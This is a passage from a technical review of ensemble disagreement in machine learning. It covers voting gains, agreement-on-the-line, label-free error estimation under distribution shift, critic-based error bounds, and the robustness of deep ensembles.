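As the error identity implies, disagreement can rise because members share fewer errors or because some are weak. The table shows both cases for six three-member ensembles. In the first three rows, each member is wrong on 20% of inputs and only the overlap of their errors changes. In the last three, the errors are independent, one member is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the other two get steadily worse from row to row.

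| Member errors | Disagreement | Vote error | Gain over the best member | Gain over the average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%; all miss the same 15% | 10% | 15% | +5 | +5 |
| 20%, 20%, 20%; all miss the same 10% | 20% | 10% | +10 | +10 |
| 20%, 20%, 20%; all miss the same 5% | 30% | 5% | +15 | +15 |
| 10%, 20%, 20%; independent | 28% | 7.2% | +2.8 | +9.5 |
| 10%, 30%, 30%; independent | 36.7% | 13.2% | −3.2 | +10.1 |
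| 10%, 40%, 40%; independent | 44% | 20.8% | −10.8 | +9.2 |

Among the equal members, the gain rises by five points for each extra ten points of disagreement. In the lower half, disagreement also rises, but the two weaker members increasingly outvote the best one when it is right. If errors are independent and the best member is wrong on 10% of inputs, the vote is as accurate as the best member when the other two are each wrong on 25%, and less accurate when they are wrong more often.

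Across all six ensembles, the rank correlation between disagreement and gain over the best member is −0.6. The correlation between disagreement and gain over the average member is about +0.3, because weak members lower the average as well as the vote. The negative correlation alone therefore doesn't show that disagreement is harmful. Kim's raw and adjusted correlations on the two multiple-choice sets follow the same pattern. The raw correlations mostly compare ensembles of strong models with ensembles of weak ones, while the adjusted correlations compare ensembles of similar strength.

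This also reconciles Kim's results with those of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who mainly compared models within four percentage points of one another in accuracy. Kim's models ranged from 49% to 85% on MMLU-Pro. The ensembles in the Gontijo-Lopes study could also use the members' confidence, which lets a strong member outweigh a weak one, whereas Kim's votes counted every member equally.

### The average member and the best member

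Tieman and Markou's ensembles of five models show how much the two baselines can differ. They tested 38 language models on ten sets of questions. To measure diversity without labels, they collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and checked how much better two models' replies to the same prompt compress together than separately. They then removed the part predicted by the replies' length and mix of characters. From the 501,942 possible ensembles, they selected the 200 most diverse by this measure and compared them with ensembles whose members were about equally accurate.

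| Correct answers per 100 questions | Diverse ensembles | Ensembles of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Vote, at least three of five must agree | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Vote, most common answer wins | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

When the most common answer wins, the diverse ensembles make 37% fewer errors than their average member, a large ensemble improvement rate (EIR). They still make 43% more errors than their best member, counting ties as errors. Tieman and Markou chose the best member on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, so the choice didn't depend on the answers used for scoring. Neither kind of vote was as accurate as the best member.

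Diversity still helped a little at equal accuracy. After a further statistical correction for small remaining differences in accuracy, the diverse ensembles gave 0.84 more correct and 1.26 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions under the three-of-five rule. This rule leaves about 16 questions in 100 unanswered, so it might suit a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one. The diverse ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 15 for their best member. When they did answer, however, they were right 83.6% of the time, slightly less often than the best member was on all questions.

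Mixed ensembles can do very well when their members are of similar strength. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system for detecting harmful German tweets that came first in all four parts of a contest. Nine fine-tuned language models voted in each part, in three groups that differed in the underlying model, the training method or the classes they had trained on. The team favoured groups whose scores on different portions of the training data were only weakly correlated. Models trained for one part were about as accurate as those trained for all four, so the variety reduced accuracy only slightly. But the contest compared whole systems, and this one also used 2,634 artificial training tweets, so its success can't be credited to variety alone.

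### What surveys cannot show about cause

Surveys only observe finished models. Language models that share fewer errors may also differ in training data, maker, size and age, and any of these could affect how well they vote together. Adjusting for accuracy does not remove these other differences, so Kim describes the adjusted correlations as associations, not effects of diversity. The grades of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues have the same limitation, because a model such as CLIP differs from a ResNet-50 in both its training objective and its data.

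There is also less evidence than the number of ensembles suggests. Each of the 30 models on MMLU-Pro belongs to 406 of the 4,060 three-member ensembles, so a single unusual model can affect a tenth of the data. Kim therefore resampled models instead of treating the ensembles as independent cases, and Tieman and Markou did the same for their pairs of models. Differences between question sets are also hard to interpret. MuSiQue differs from MMLU-Pro in its answer format, scoring and pool of models, and any of these might explain why disagreement was no use there.

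Testing whether diversity lowers ensemble error requires changing how much the members' errors overlap while keeping their accuracy fixed. Sadrtdinov and colleagues came close by comparing shared with separate pre-training, which gave the same average member error. Kim cites work on language models by David Baek and colleagues (2026) in which shaping the distribution of errors improved majority votes.

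## Shifted data: estimating test error from disagreement

A deployed classifier often receives inputs that differ from its training data, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Labels for the new inputs are usually missing, so a label-free estimate of error would be most useful under such a distribution shift. But the calibration that the generalization disagreement equality (GDE) relies on is also least certain under shift.

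### Training on one style of picture and testing on others

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of ResNet50 networks on one of these four styles, then measured each pair's error and disagreement on all four. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

Disagreement stayed close to error for many combinations of training and test style. The pre-trained networks had only three exceptions: training on photographs and testing on either cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. All three cross between photographs and drawn images. Without labels, a user could not have known in advance that the equality would fail for these combinations, which is why Kirsch and Gal object to relying on it.

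On unfamiliar styles, disagreement often matched test error more closely for the pre-trained networks than for the networks with random starts. Jiang and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, because shared pre-training should make both networks rely on the same features and so disagree too rarely. They don't explain the result, but one explanation that would fit their theorem is that pre-training on varied images keeps the vote shares closer to calibrated on a new style, whereas networks that have seen only sketches may all make the same mistakes on photographs.

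Disagreement between two runs did much worse in a broader comparison. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing ways of estimating error without labels on 18 groups of shifted test sets. The raw disagreement rate, used as the error estimate, was off by 14.9 percentage points on average, the worst of the nine. It was the best of the nine on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where it was off by 7.0 points on average, but it was off by more than 30 points on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

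### Agreement on a line

Disagreement can help estimate test error even when the two are not equal. Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts, a model's accuracy on the shifted data is almost a linear function of its accuracy on the original data. This line can be used to predict a new model's accuracy, but fitting it requires labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement rate of two neural networks (one minus their disagreement rate) often follows nearly the same line when agreement on the shifted data is plotted against agreement on the original data. In those cases, the line can be estimated approximately without labels, because measuring agreement requires only the networks' predictions.

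The lines are straight on the probit scale. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so the probit of 50% is 0, that of 84.1% is 1 and that of 97.7% is 2. This stretches differences near 100%. The step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit, the two relations are

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{in}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{in}}) + b,$$

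where "in" marks the original distribution and "out" the shifted one.

Baek and colleagues studied more than 20 shifts and hundreds of networks, and described three regularities:

- when accuracy follows a clear line ($R^2$ of at least 0.95), so does agreement;
- when both follow clear lines, the slopes and intercepts are almost the same;
- when accuracy follows a line only weakly ($R^2$ of at most 0.75), agreement does too.

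The table gives the fits for their eight main shifts.

| Shifted data | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | $R^2$: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (CIFAR-10 collected again) | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (ImageNet collected again) | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
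| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762, 0.766 | −0.289, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 |
| fMoW (satellite images, new years and regions) | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |

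For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, the accuracy line predicts 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and the agreement line predicts 88.6%. On CIFAR-10.2 the predictions are 83.6% and 87.6%, so the agreement line would overestimate accuracy by four points. Baek and colleagues compared the slopes of the two lines on 1,000 random groups of ten networks for each of the six clearly linear shifts, and found a statistically significant difference only on CIFAR-10.2.

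The pattern does not follow from the GDE, which concerns runs of a single training procedure. Baek and colleagues found that pairs of networks with different architectures lay on the line, as did different checkpoints from one training run, although the agreement of such pairs does not generally equal their accuracy. If two networks are each right on 95% of the original images but agree on only 92%, using their agreement as an estimate of accuracy gives a figure three points too low. The line method instead uses agreement to estimate how the shift changes such rates, then applies that change to the accuracy measured on labelled original data.

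### Two ways to estimate accuracy from the line

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two procedures. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of each network on labelled data from the original distribution.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on the original data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line through the pairs, which gives estimates of $a$ and $b$.
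4. Put the probit of each network's original accuracy into the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

ALine-S uses the shifted agreement rates only to fit the line. ALine-D also uses how far each pair lies from the line. Averaging the accuracy relation over two networks $h$ and $h'$, and using the agreement relation to replace $b$, gives

$$\tfrac12\big(w_h + w_{h'}\big) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{out}}) + a\Big(\tfrac12\big(u_h + u_{h'}\big) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{in}})\Big),$$

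where $u$ is the probit of a network's known original accuracy and $w$ is the probit of its unknown shifted accuracy. Every pair contributes one such equation, and least squares finds the values of $w$ that fit them best. With fewer than three networks the equations have no unique solution.

Suppose networks A, B and C have original accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%, and their pairs agree as follows:

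| Pair | Agreement on original data | Agreement on shifted data | Shifted agreement on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | 84% | 83.8% |
| A and C | 82% | 70% | 71.7% |
| B and C | 80% | 71% | 69.5% |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.20. ALine-S uses it to estimate shifted accuracies of 88.3% for A, 81.2% for B and 69.5% for C. ALine-D gives 86.6%, 83.7% and 69.1%. Its estimate is lower than ALine-S's for A, which agreed with C less often than the line predicts, and higher for B, which agreed with C more often.

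The next table compares the average errors of these estimates, in percentage points, with those of two other methods. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled original inputs below it equals the model's error on those inputs. Its estimate of the error on shifted data is the share of shifted inputs below the same threshold. The second method, in the last column, uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate.

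| Shifted data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell images from new laboratory batches) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

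On most of the shifts with clear lines, using the line instead of raw agreement made the estimation error much smaller. ATC was about as accurate as ALine-D on average for several of these shifts, but it was unreliable for networks with low accuracy, while ALine-D worked equally well for good and bad networks. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which have no clear line, ALine-D was off by about five points. It was still more accurate than most of the other methods, although on iWildCam a model's average confidence gave a slightly better estimate, with an error of 4.46 points.

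Someone interested in a single network can use checkpoints from its training instead of training many other networks. Baek and colleagues saved the predictions of one ResNet18 every five epochs as it trained on CIFAR-10, and those of one ResNet50 every epoch as it trained on ImageNet. The checkpoints of each run gave a usable line, and ALine-D estimated their accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

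### Why the pattern is reported only for neural networks

On CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found that the accuracies of neural networks, linear models, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of classifier lay on one line. In some model families other than neural networks, agreement also followed a straight line, but its slope and intercept did not match those for accuracy. Using the agreement line to estimate accuracy would therefore give wrong results for a random forest, even where both lines fit well.

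Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks show this pattern and other kinds of model don't. Accuracy is not the reason, since pairs of inaccurate networks also showed it. The calibration theorem behind the GDE does not cover pairs of networks with different architectures or pairs of checkpoints from one run. The pattern is therefore an observation about the networks and shifts they tested, and it need not hold for others. With lightly fine-tuned models, for example, it depends on which source of randomness differs between runs.

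Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied random-feature regression models, a case simple enough for exact formulas. The true relation is linear, the inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two models' outputs. The formulas describe the limit in which the number of training examples $n$, the number of random units $N$ and the number of input features grow in proportion.

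If two models share their training data but have different random units, have more units than examples, and use no regularisation, the formula for their disagreement splits into two factors:

$$\text{Dis}_{\text{in}} = C_{\text{in}}\,\frac{n}{N-n}, \qquad \text{Dis}_{\text{out}} = C_{\text{out}}\,\frac{n}{N-n}.$$

The constants $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ depend on the data and the shift but not on the width $N$, so widening the models shrinks both disagreements by the same factor. Models of different widths therefore lie on a line through the origin with slope $C_{\text{out}}/C_{\text{in}}$. Models trained on separate data also follow a line with this slope, but usually with a non-zero intercept.

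Lee and colleagues proved that the test error follows a line with the same slope as the line for disagreement, but its intercept can differ. Dern and colleagues' result suggests that this is because disagreement follows the part of the error that shrinks with width and carries no information about the rest. Taking both slope and intercept from disagreement would then bias the estimate of the shifted error by a constant.

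With regularisation, the line is only approximate. There is no line if the models have fewer units than training examples, or if they share their random units and differ only in their training data.

Lee and colleagues varied the width from 3,000 to 49,000 units in experiments with two-class versions of CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17, using 1,000 training examples. Disagreement followed a line on all three data sets, although real images violate the assumptions of the theory. Error did not follow a clear line on Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which affects error but not disagreement, because disagreement does not depend on the labels.

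This weakens the check that Baek and colleagues recommend, which is to see whether agreement follows a line and, if it does, to rely on that line to estimate accuracy. For the neural networks they tested on Camelyon17, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so the check would have given a warning. For Lee and colleagues' models on the same data set, disagreement passed the check, but error did not follow a line.

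### A test on 29 shifted data sets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement-on-the-line against nine other methods of predicting performance without labels. It used 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets, 27 of images and two of text. For each data set, it computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracies. This measures how well a method orders the models, but not how close its estimates are to the true accuracies. The study ranked different architectures together, which is harder than comparing only models with the same architecture, as many earlier studies had done.

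Agreement reached a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any other method. ATC did so on 19. The results varied widely with the kind of shift:

| Shifted data | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions such as blur and fog) | 0.991 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 |
| PACS | 0.909 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 |
| DomainNet (six styles of picture, 345 classes) | 0.433 |
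| ImageNet-A | 0.197 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 |

Artificial corruptions were the easiest shifts for most methods, and earlier studies had relied on them heavily. A negative correlation is worse than none for choosing a model, because the method tends to rank worse models higher. The result on Camelyon17 is compatible with the moderate average error that Baek and colleagues reported there, since the two studies used different models and estimates can be roughly the right size but still rank the models wrongly.

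RxRx1 provides evidence against calibration as the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that their models had a much higher class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1, with a correlation of 0.979 against 0.926. Baek and colleagues' figures for RxRx1 fit this result. Taking agreement as accuracy, as the GDE does, was wrong by 8.7 points, while ALine-D was wrong by less than 0.3. The linear relation that ALine-D uses can therefore hold under a shift that breaks both calibration and the GDE.

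Yu and colleagues compared training choices on PACS and found that agreement worked best for models pre-trained with labels, while the other three leading methods worked best for models that started from CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that the GDE holds better after pre-training with labels, but they did not test this directly. Switching from a ResNet-50 to a larger transformer network, ViT-B/16, made most methods less accurate, with ATC as the exception. Agreement also ranked models slightly less well when their training included techniques meant to improve performance on shifted data. Its correlation was 0.909 for models with ordinary training and between 0.854 and 0.893 for models trained with four such techniques.

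### Why shared shortcuts defeat the method

Almost every method did worst on data sets with a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. In the CelebA data set of faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the training images are women. Yu and colleagues tested the models on 180 images of blond men, whom models trained in the ordinary way tended to label "not blond" with high confidence. Agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.162 on CelebA, and of 0.473 on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are misleading.

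Testing on a narrow group of images does not cause the difficulty. When Yu and colleagues tested the models on each of the seven PACS categories separately, the correlations for agreement were between 0.677 and 0.916. A category such as "dog" is also a narrow group, but the training data contain no misleading shortcut for it.

Separately trained models tend to learn the same shortcut because it is usually the easiest rule that fits the training data. They then make the same mistakes on inputs where the shortcut fails, and these mistakes produce no disagreement. With two classes the relation can even reverse. Suppose every image in the test group has the same chance $q$ that a random run mislabels it. The error is $q$ and the disagreement rate is $2q(1-q)$:

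| Error on the group | Disagreement on the group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 18% |

Once error exceeds 50%, disagreement falls as the models get worse, so models that are wrong on 90% of the group look as good as models that are wrong on 10%. A fitted line does not solve this, because networks that rely more on the shortcut may agree more often on both the original and the shifted data, but on wrong labels in the shifted data. The agreement line then slopes upwards while accuracy on the shifted data falls. This reversal is possible in CelebA, Waterbirds, CheXpert and Camelyon17, which are all two-class problems.

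### Comparing with a model trained elsewhere

One remedy is to replace the second training run with a model trained on different data. Li and colleagues used CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP, without further training. They estimated a classifier's test error as the rate at which its labels differed from the outside model's. These estimates were off by 10.3 points on average with CLIP and 9.2 with SigLIP, compared with 14.9 for disagreement between runs of the same procedure. The outside models may do better because they share fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

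Their full method, FRAP, rescales the outside model's probabilities to match the classifier's overall confidence, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It scores each input by how closely the classifier's own probabilities match this average. As in ATC, it then finds the threshold below which the share of labelled original inputs equals the classifier's known error on them, and takes the share of shifted inputs below that threshold as the estimated error. With CLIP as the outside model, the estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, slightly better than the 6.7 of the best existing method.

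The outside model contributes less than this suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced it with randomly generated probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still lower than for ATC. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold set on labelled data. The outside model must also suit the task. On handwritten digits, FRAP with CLIP had an error of 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for a simple average of the classifier's confidence.

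Another remedy is to compare the full sets of probabilities that two models predict, rather than only their top labels. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, found that divergences between these probabilities gave better estimates of error on shifted data than disagreement between labels did.

### Bounding the error with a critic

All these estimates can be too low without the user knowing. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead compute an upper bound on the error. They train a second model, the critic, to disagree with the classifier as much as possible on the shifted data while agreeing with it on the original data, rather than relying on chance disagreement between training runs.

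The disagreement discrepancy of a classifier $h$ and a critic $h'$ is the difference between their disagreement rates on the two distributions:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{Dis}_{\text{out}}(h,h') - \text{Dis}_{\text{in}}(h,h').$$

A classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels. If the critic always gave the correct label, the discrepancy would therefore be exactly the rise in error caused by the shift. The correct labels are unknown, but they were not chosen to make this particular classifier look bad, whereas the critic was trained for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the discrepancy of the correct labels. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

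$$\text{Err}_{\text{out}}(h) \;\leq\; \text{Err}_{\text{in}}(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{in}} + 4n_{\text{out}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}},$$

where the error on the right and the discrepancy are measured on samples of $n_{\text{in}}$ labelled original inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ unlabelled shifted ones. The square root allows for chance variation in the samples.

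Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of the original inputs, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of the original inputs and 20% of the shifted ones. The discrepancy is 18 points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 1\%$, the sampling term adds 3.4 points, so the error on the shifted data is at most 26.4%. With only 1,000 of each, the sampling term rises to 10.7 points and the limit to 33.7%.

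The assumption would be trivially true if the critic could be any function, but the bound would then be useless, because some function disagrees with the classifier on every shifted input. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict critics to linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its class scores. Earlier work suggests that such functions can be accurate on shifted data, so the correct labelling is probably not far more complicated than the critics. Class scores hold less information than the features, so critics that use them are more limited and the bound is tighter.

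The bound was tested on 11 image data sets. The table gives the results for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are a special case.

| Method | Average gap between estimate and true error, in points | Share of shifts where the true error did not exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport, another estimator | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 | 100% |
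| Critic using class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using class scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC's error estimates were close on average, but they were too low on 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that such estimators underestimated error most where the true accuracy was lowest. The critic's bound was almost never too low, but it was typically much too high. It is more useful for checking whether a model could be failing badly than for estimating its error closely.

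The bound is less reliable for classifiers trained with domain-adversarial methods, which use unlabelled shifted data to learn features that do not distinguish original inputs from shifted ones. A critic with a large discrepancy $\Delta$ would distinguish them, since one could guess "shifted" whenever the critic and the classifier disagree. With equal numbers of original and shifted inputs, this guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. If the features allow at most 55% correct guesses, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, however much the error has risen. For these classifiers, the bound from class scores held for only 75% of the shifts.

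The assumption is equivalent to the bound except for the sampling terms, so researchers who have labels for the shifted data can check it afterwards. In the conference version of the paper, Rosenfeld and Garg report that this test confirmed the assumption with high probability on more than half of their data sets and never showed it to be false. Users without labels cannot run the test and must trust that their shift resembles the ones already tested.

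### A flaw in how critics are trained

The guarantee also depends on finding a critic whose discrepancy is nearly as large as possible. If training stops at a worse critic, the bound looks tighter than it should and may be false. Since training cannot optimise the disagreement rate itself, it uses a smooth substitute. For the original data, Rosenfeld and Garg use ordinary cross-entropy, with the classifier's labels as targets. For the shifted data they use

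$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(s_y - \text{mean of the other scores}\big)\Big),$$

where $s_y$ is the critic's score for the class $y$ that the classifier predicts. The loss is small when that score is well below the average of the others.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, minimising this combined loss can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can be any function. The failure occurs on inputs that appear in both distributions. If an input is 0.8 times as common in the original data as in the shifted data, disagreeing on it raises the discrepancy, because it adds more disagreement to the shifted data than to the original data. But with three classes, the combined loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's label a probability of about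 35% and each other label about 32.5%, so the critic agrees with the classifier where it should disagree.

In general the problem affects inputs whose relative frequency lies between $K/(2K-2)$ and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes. That range is 0.75 to 1 for three classes and about 0.56 to 1 for ten. With two classes the range is empty, so the loss works as intended. A similar loss by Ginsberg and colleagues, designed to detect harmful shifts, is affected over a wider range, from $1/(K-1)$ to 1.

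Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement loss with $-\log(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label. The D-BAT penalty of Pagliardini and colleagues reduces to the same loss when the first model is completely certain of its label. Marchant and colleagues' proof that the new loss leads to the largest discrepancy for any number of classes needs a further condition. For the input above, the new loss is lowest when $p_y$ is about 44%, however the critic divides the remaining 56%. If all of it goes to one other class, the critic disagrees with the classifier, as it should, but if it is split evenly between the other two classes, each gets 28% and the critic still agrees. The new loss therefore allows the best critic where the older loss excludes it, but does not guarantee it.

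Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss did better in almost 80% of them, finding the larger discrepancy. They also altered part of the shifted data to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. When they altered half of the inputs, the new loss always found a larger discrepancy than the losses of Rosenfeld and Garg and of Ginsberg and colleagues.

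Better critics also helped to detect harmful shifts. To test for one, researchers train a critic to disagree with a classifier on a few new inputs, and raise an alarm if it succeeds more often than it would on familiar ones. Marchant and colleagues tried this on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. They scored each loss by the chance that a harmful shift ranks above a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. With ten new records, the new loss scored 91% and Ginsberg and colleagues' loss scored 82%. With fifty, both scored above 99%.

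When Marchant and colleagues asked for a small probability of failure, the bound on the error still failed more often than that with either loss, although less often with the new one for most settings. Their 130 combinations included networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, for which the assumption about the critic is doubtful whichever loss is used.

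## Shifted data: disagreement and the gain from ensembling

Separately trained models usually disagree more on shifted data than on data like their training set. Training pushes them towards the same labels on familiar inputs and constrains them much less elsewhere. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) uses this lack of constraint to make an ensemble from one trained network. It adds random changes in a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that the outputs on a calibration set hardly change. The resulting networks agree on the calibration data but can differ on data unlike it.

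When error is estimated without labels, a rise in disagreement on shifted data is a warning that error may have risen too. The rise does not by itself show that voting helps more. A vote can only correct errors that the members don't all share, and more disagreement can mean more of these, but the members also make more errors overall on shifted data.

### Comparing the two test sets

The comparison requires the disagreement rate, the average member error, the disagreement-error ratio (DER) and the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), each measured on both the original and the shifted test sets.

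Suppose a very large ensemble chooses between two classes. On 10% of the original inputs, 30% of the members are wrong. On another 2%, all of them are wrong, and on the rest, none is. On 20% of the shifted inputs, 30% of the members are wrong. On another 14%, all of them are wrong, and on the rest, none is.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| Average member error | 5% | 20% |
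| DER | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Vote error | 2% | 14% |
| Errors removed by voting, in points | 3 | 6 |
| EIR | 60% | 30% |

Disagreement doubles, but the average error quadruples, so the DER halves. The inputs that every member gets wrong add to the error without adding disagreement. If their share had stayed at 2%, the average error would have been 8%, the DER 1.05 and the EIR 75%.

The table also shows that ensembling can reduce error by more percentage points under shift without removing a larger share of the errors. Shift tends to raise the percentage-point gain because there are more errors to remove.

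Theisen and colleagues proved theorems that apply to any source of test inputs on which the ensemble is competent. They found that ResNet18 ensembles were competent on CIFAR-10.1 and on all of the several CIFAR-10-C artificial corruptions they tested. Voting on those images should therefore be at least as accurate as the average member.

### The evidence that ensembles hold up well

The claim that ensembles are robust to shift rests largely on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared ensembles of ten networks, which differed only in their random starts, with single networks and several ways of estimating uncertainty that take less compute. The image experiments used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tested with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew,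 but the ensembles had the highest accuracy and, under stronger corruption, the best calibration.

Much of their evidence uses the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The table gives its quartiles over all the corrupted versions of each data set. The last two columns are calculated from these quartiles.

| Corrupted data | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Difference | Difference as a share of the single network's score |
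|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.126 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.175 | 23% |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.050 | 9% |
| ImageNet, median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.066 | 9% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.079 | 9% |

For the Brier score, the ensemble's gain over its average member is exactly the variance of the members' probabilities, by the same algebra as Krogh and Vedelsby's equation. If the single network stands in for the average member, the "difference" column therefore measures how much the members differ. It grows as the corruption gets worse, so the members spread apart. But as a share of the score, the gain shrinks on CIFAR-10 and stays flat on ImageNet, much as in the invented example. The comparison is rough because Ovadia and colleagues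 computed the quartiles separately for each method.

Ensembles were not always the best method. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that was less accurate on ordinary digits had a much better Brier score than the ensembles under strong shift. On a data set of online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing categories with random ones, and networks using dropout did better than the ensembles once more than 60% of the categories had been replaced. In the image tests, five members gave most of the benefit, though ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little.

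### Ensembles against larger single networks

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so a fair comparison should also test a larger single network. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and saw no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. They concluded that size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

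Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing models of equal accuracy. They relied on the finding from the previous section that a network's accuracy on the original data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. If ensembles were especially robust, they would be more accurate on shifted data than single networks with the same accuracy on the original data.

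Abe and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles, most of them made of four networks, on newly collected and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensembles generally did no better on the shifted data than expected of single networks with the same error on the original test data. On ImageNetV2, one line relating error on the original test data to error on the shifted data accounted for 99.5% of the variation across 93 single networks and 274 ensembles. Ensembles that mixed architectures of similar accuracy also lay on this line. The Brier score gave the same result. The one partial exception was a common measure of calibration, on which ensembles did somewhat better than expected on CIFAR-10.1.

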